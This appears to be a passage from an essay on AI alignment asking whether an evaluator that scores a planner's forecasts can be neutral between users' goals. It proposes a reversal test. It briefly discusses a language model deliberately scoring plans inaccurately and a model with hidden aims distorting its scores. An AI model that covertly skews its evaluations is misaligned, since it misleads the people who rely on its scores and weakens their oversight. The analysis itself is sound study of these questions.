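A planner needs an evaluator that is neutral, in the sense that its scores depend only on the forecast and the stated goal, and not on anything the evaluator itself wants. Such an evaluator doesn't have to be free of values, because it has to score by some standard, and that standard usually expresses what somebody values.

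One way to test this is to reverse the use of the scores. A program that rates how dignified each outcome is could serve a planner that picks the highest rating or one that picks the lowest. A neutral evaluator satisfies

$$s(o \mid \text{highest wins}) = s(o \mid \text{lowest wins}) \quad \text{for every outcome } o.$$

A fixed formula or classifier passes automatically if its only input is the forecast, because it has no information about how the planner will use the result. A prompted language model can fail because it usually receives the request as well as the forecast. If its developers have trained it to avoid helping with crimes, it may refuse to score plans for a burglary, or deliberately score them inaccurately. Most people would want this, but the model would then not be neutral between its users' goals.

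A model with hidden aims could also distort its scores, and the reversal test would miss any distortion that was the same in both directions. There is some evidence that training a model only to predict doesn't give it such aims. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes an earlier expectation that such training would produce a predictor and not an agent, and argues that this has held up through a large increase in scale. It puts the probability of the danger at 1–5%, down from 5–10%. But developers train most language models further after the prediction stage, and this evidence doesn't cover the later training.

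So an evaluator can be neutral in the sense the construction needs and can judge by human values without holding them. To score by approval, it has to predict what certain people would say under certain conditions, and someone else has to choose the people and the conditions. It will also reproduce those people's mistakes, such as the ward staff's belief that tying confused patients to their chairs preserves their dignity.
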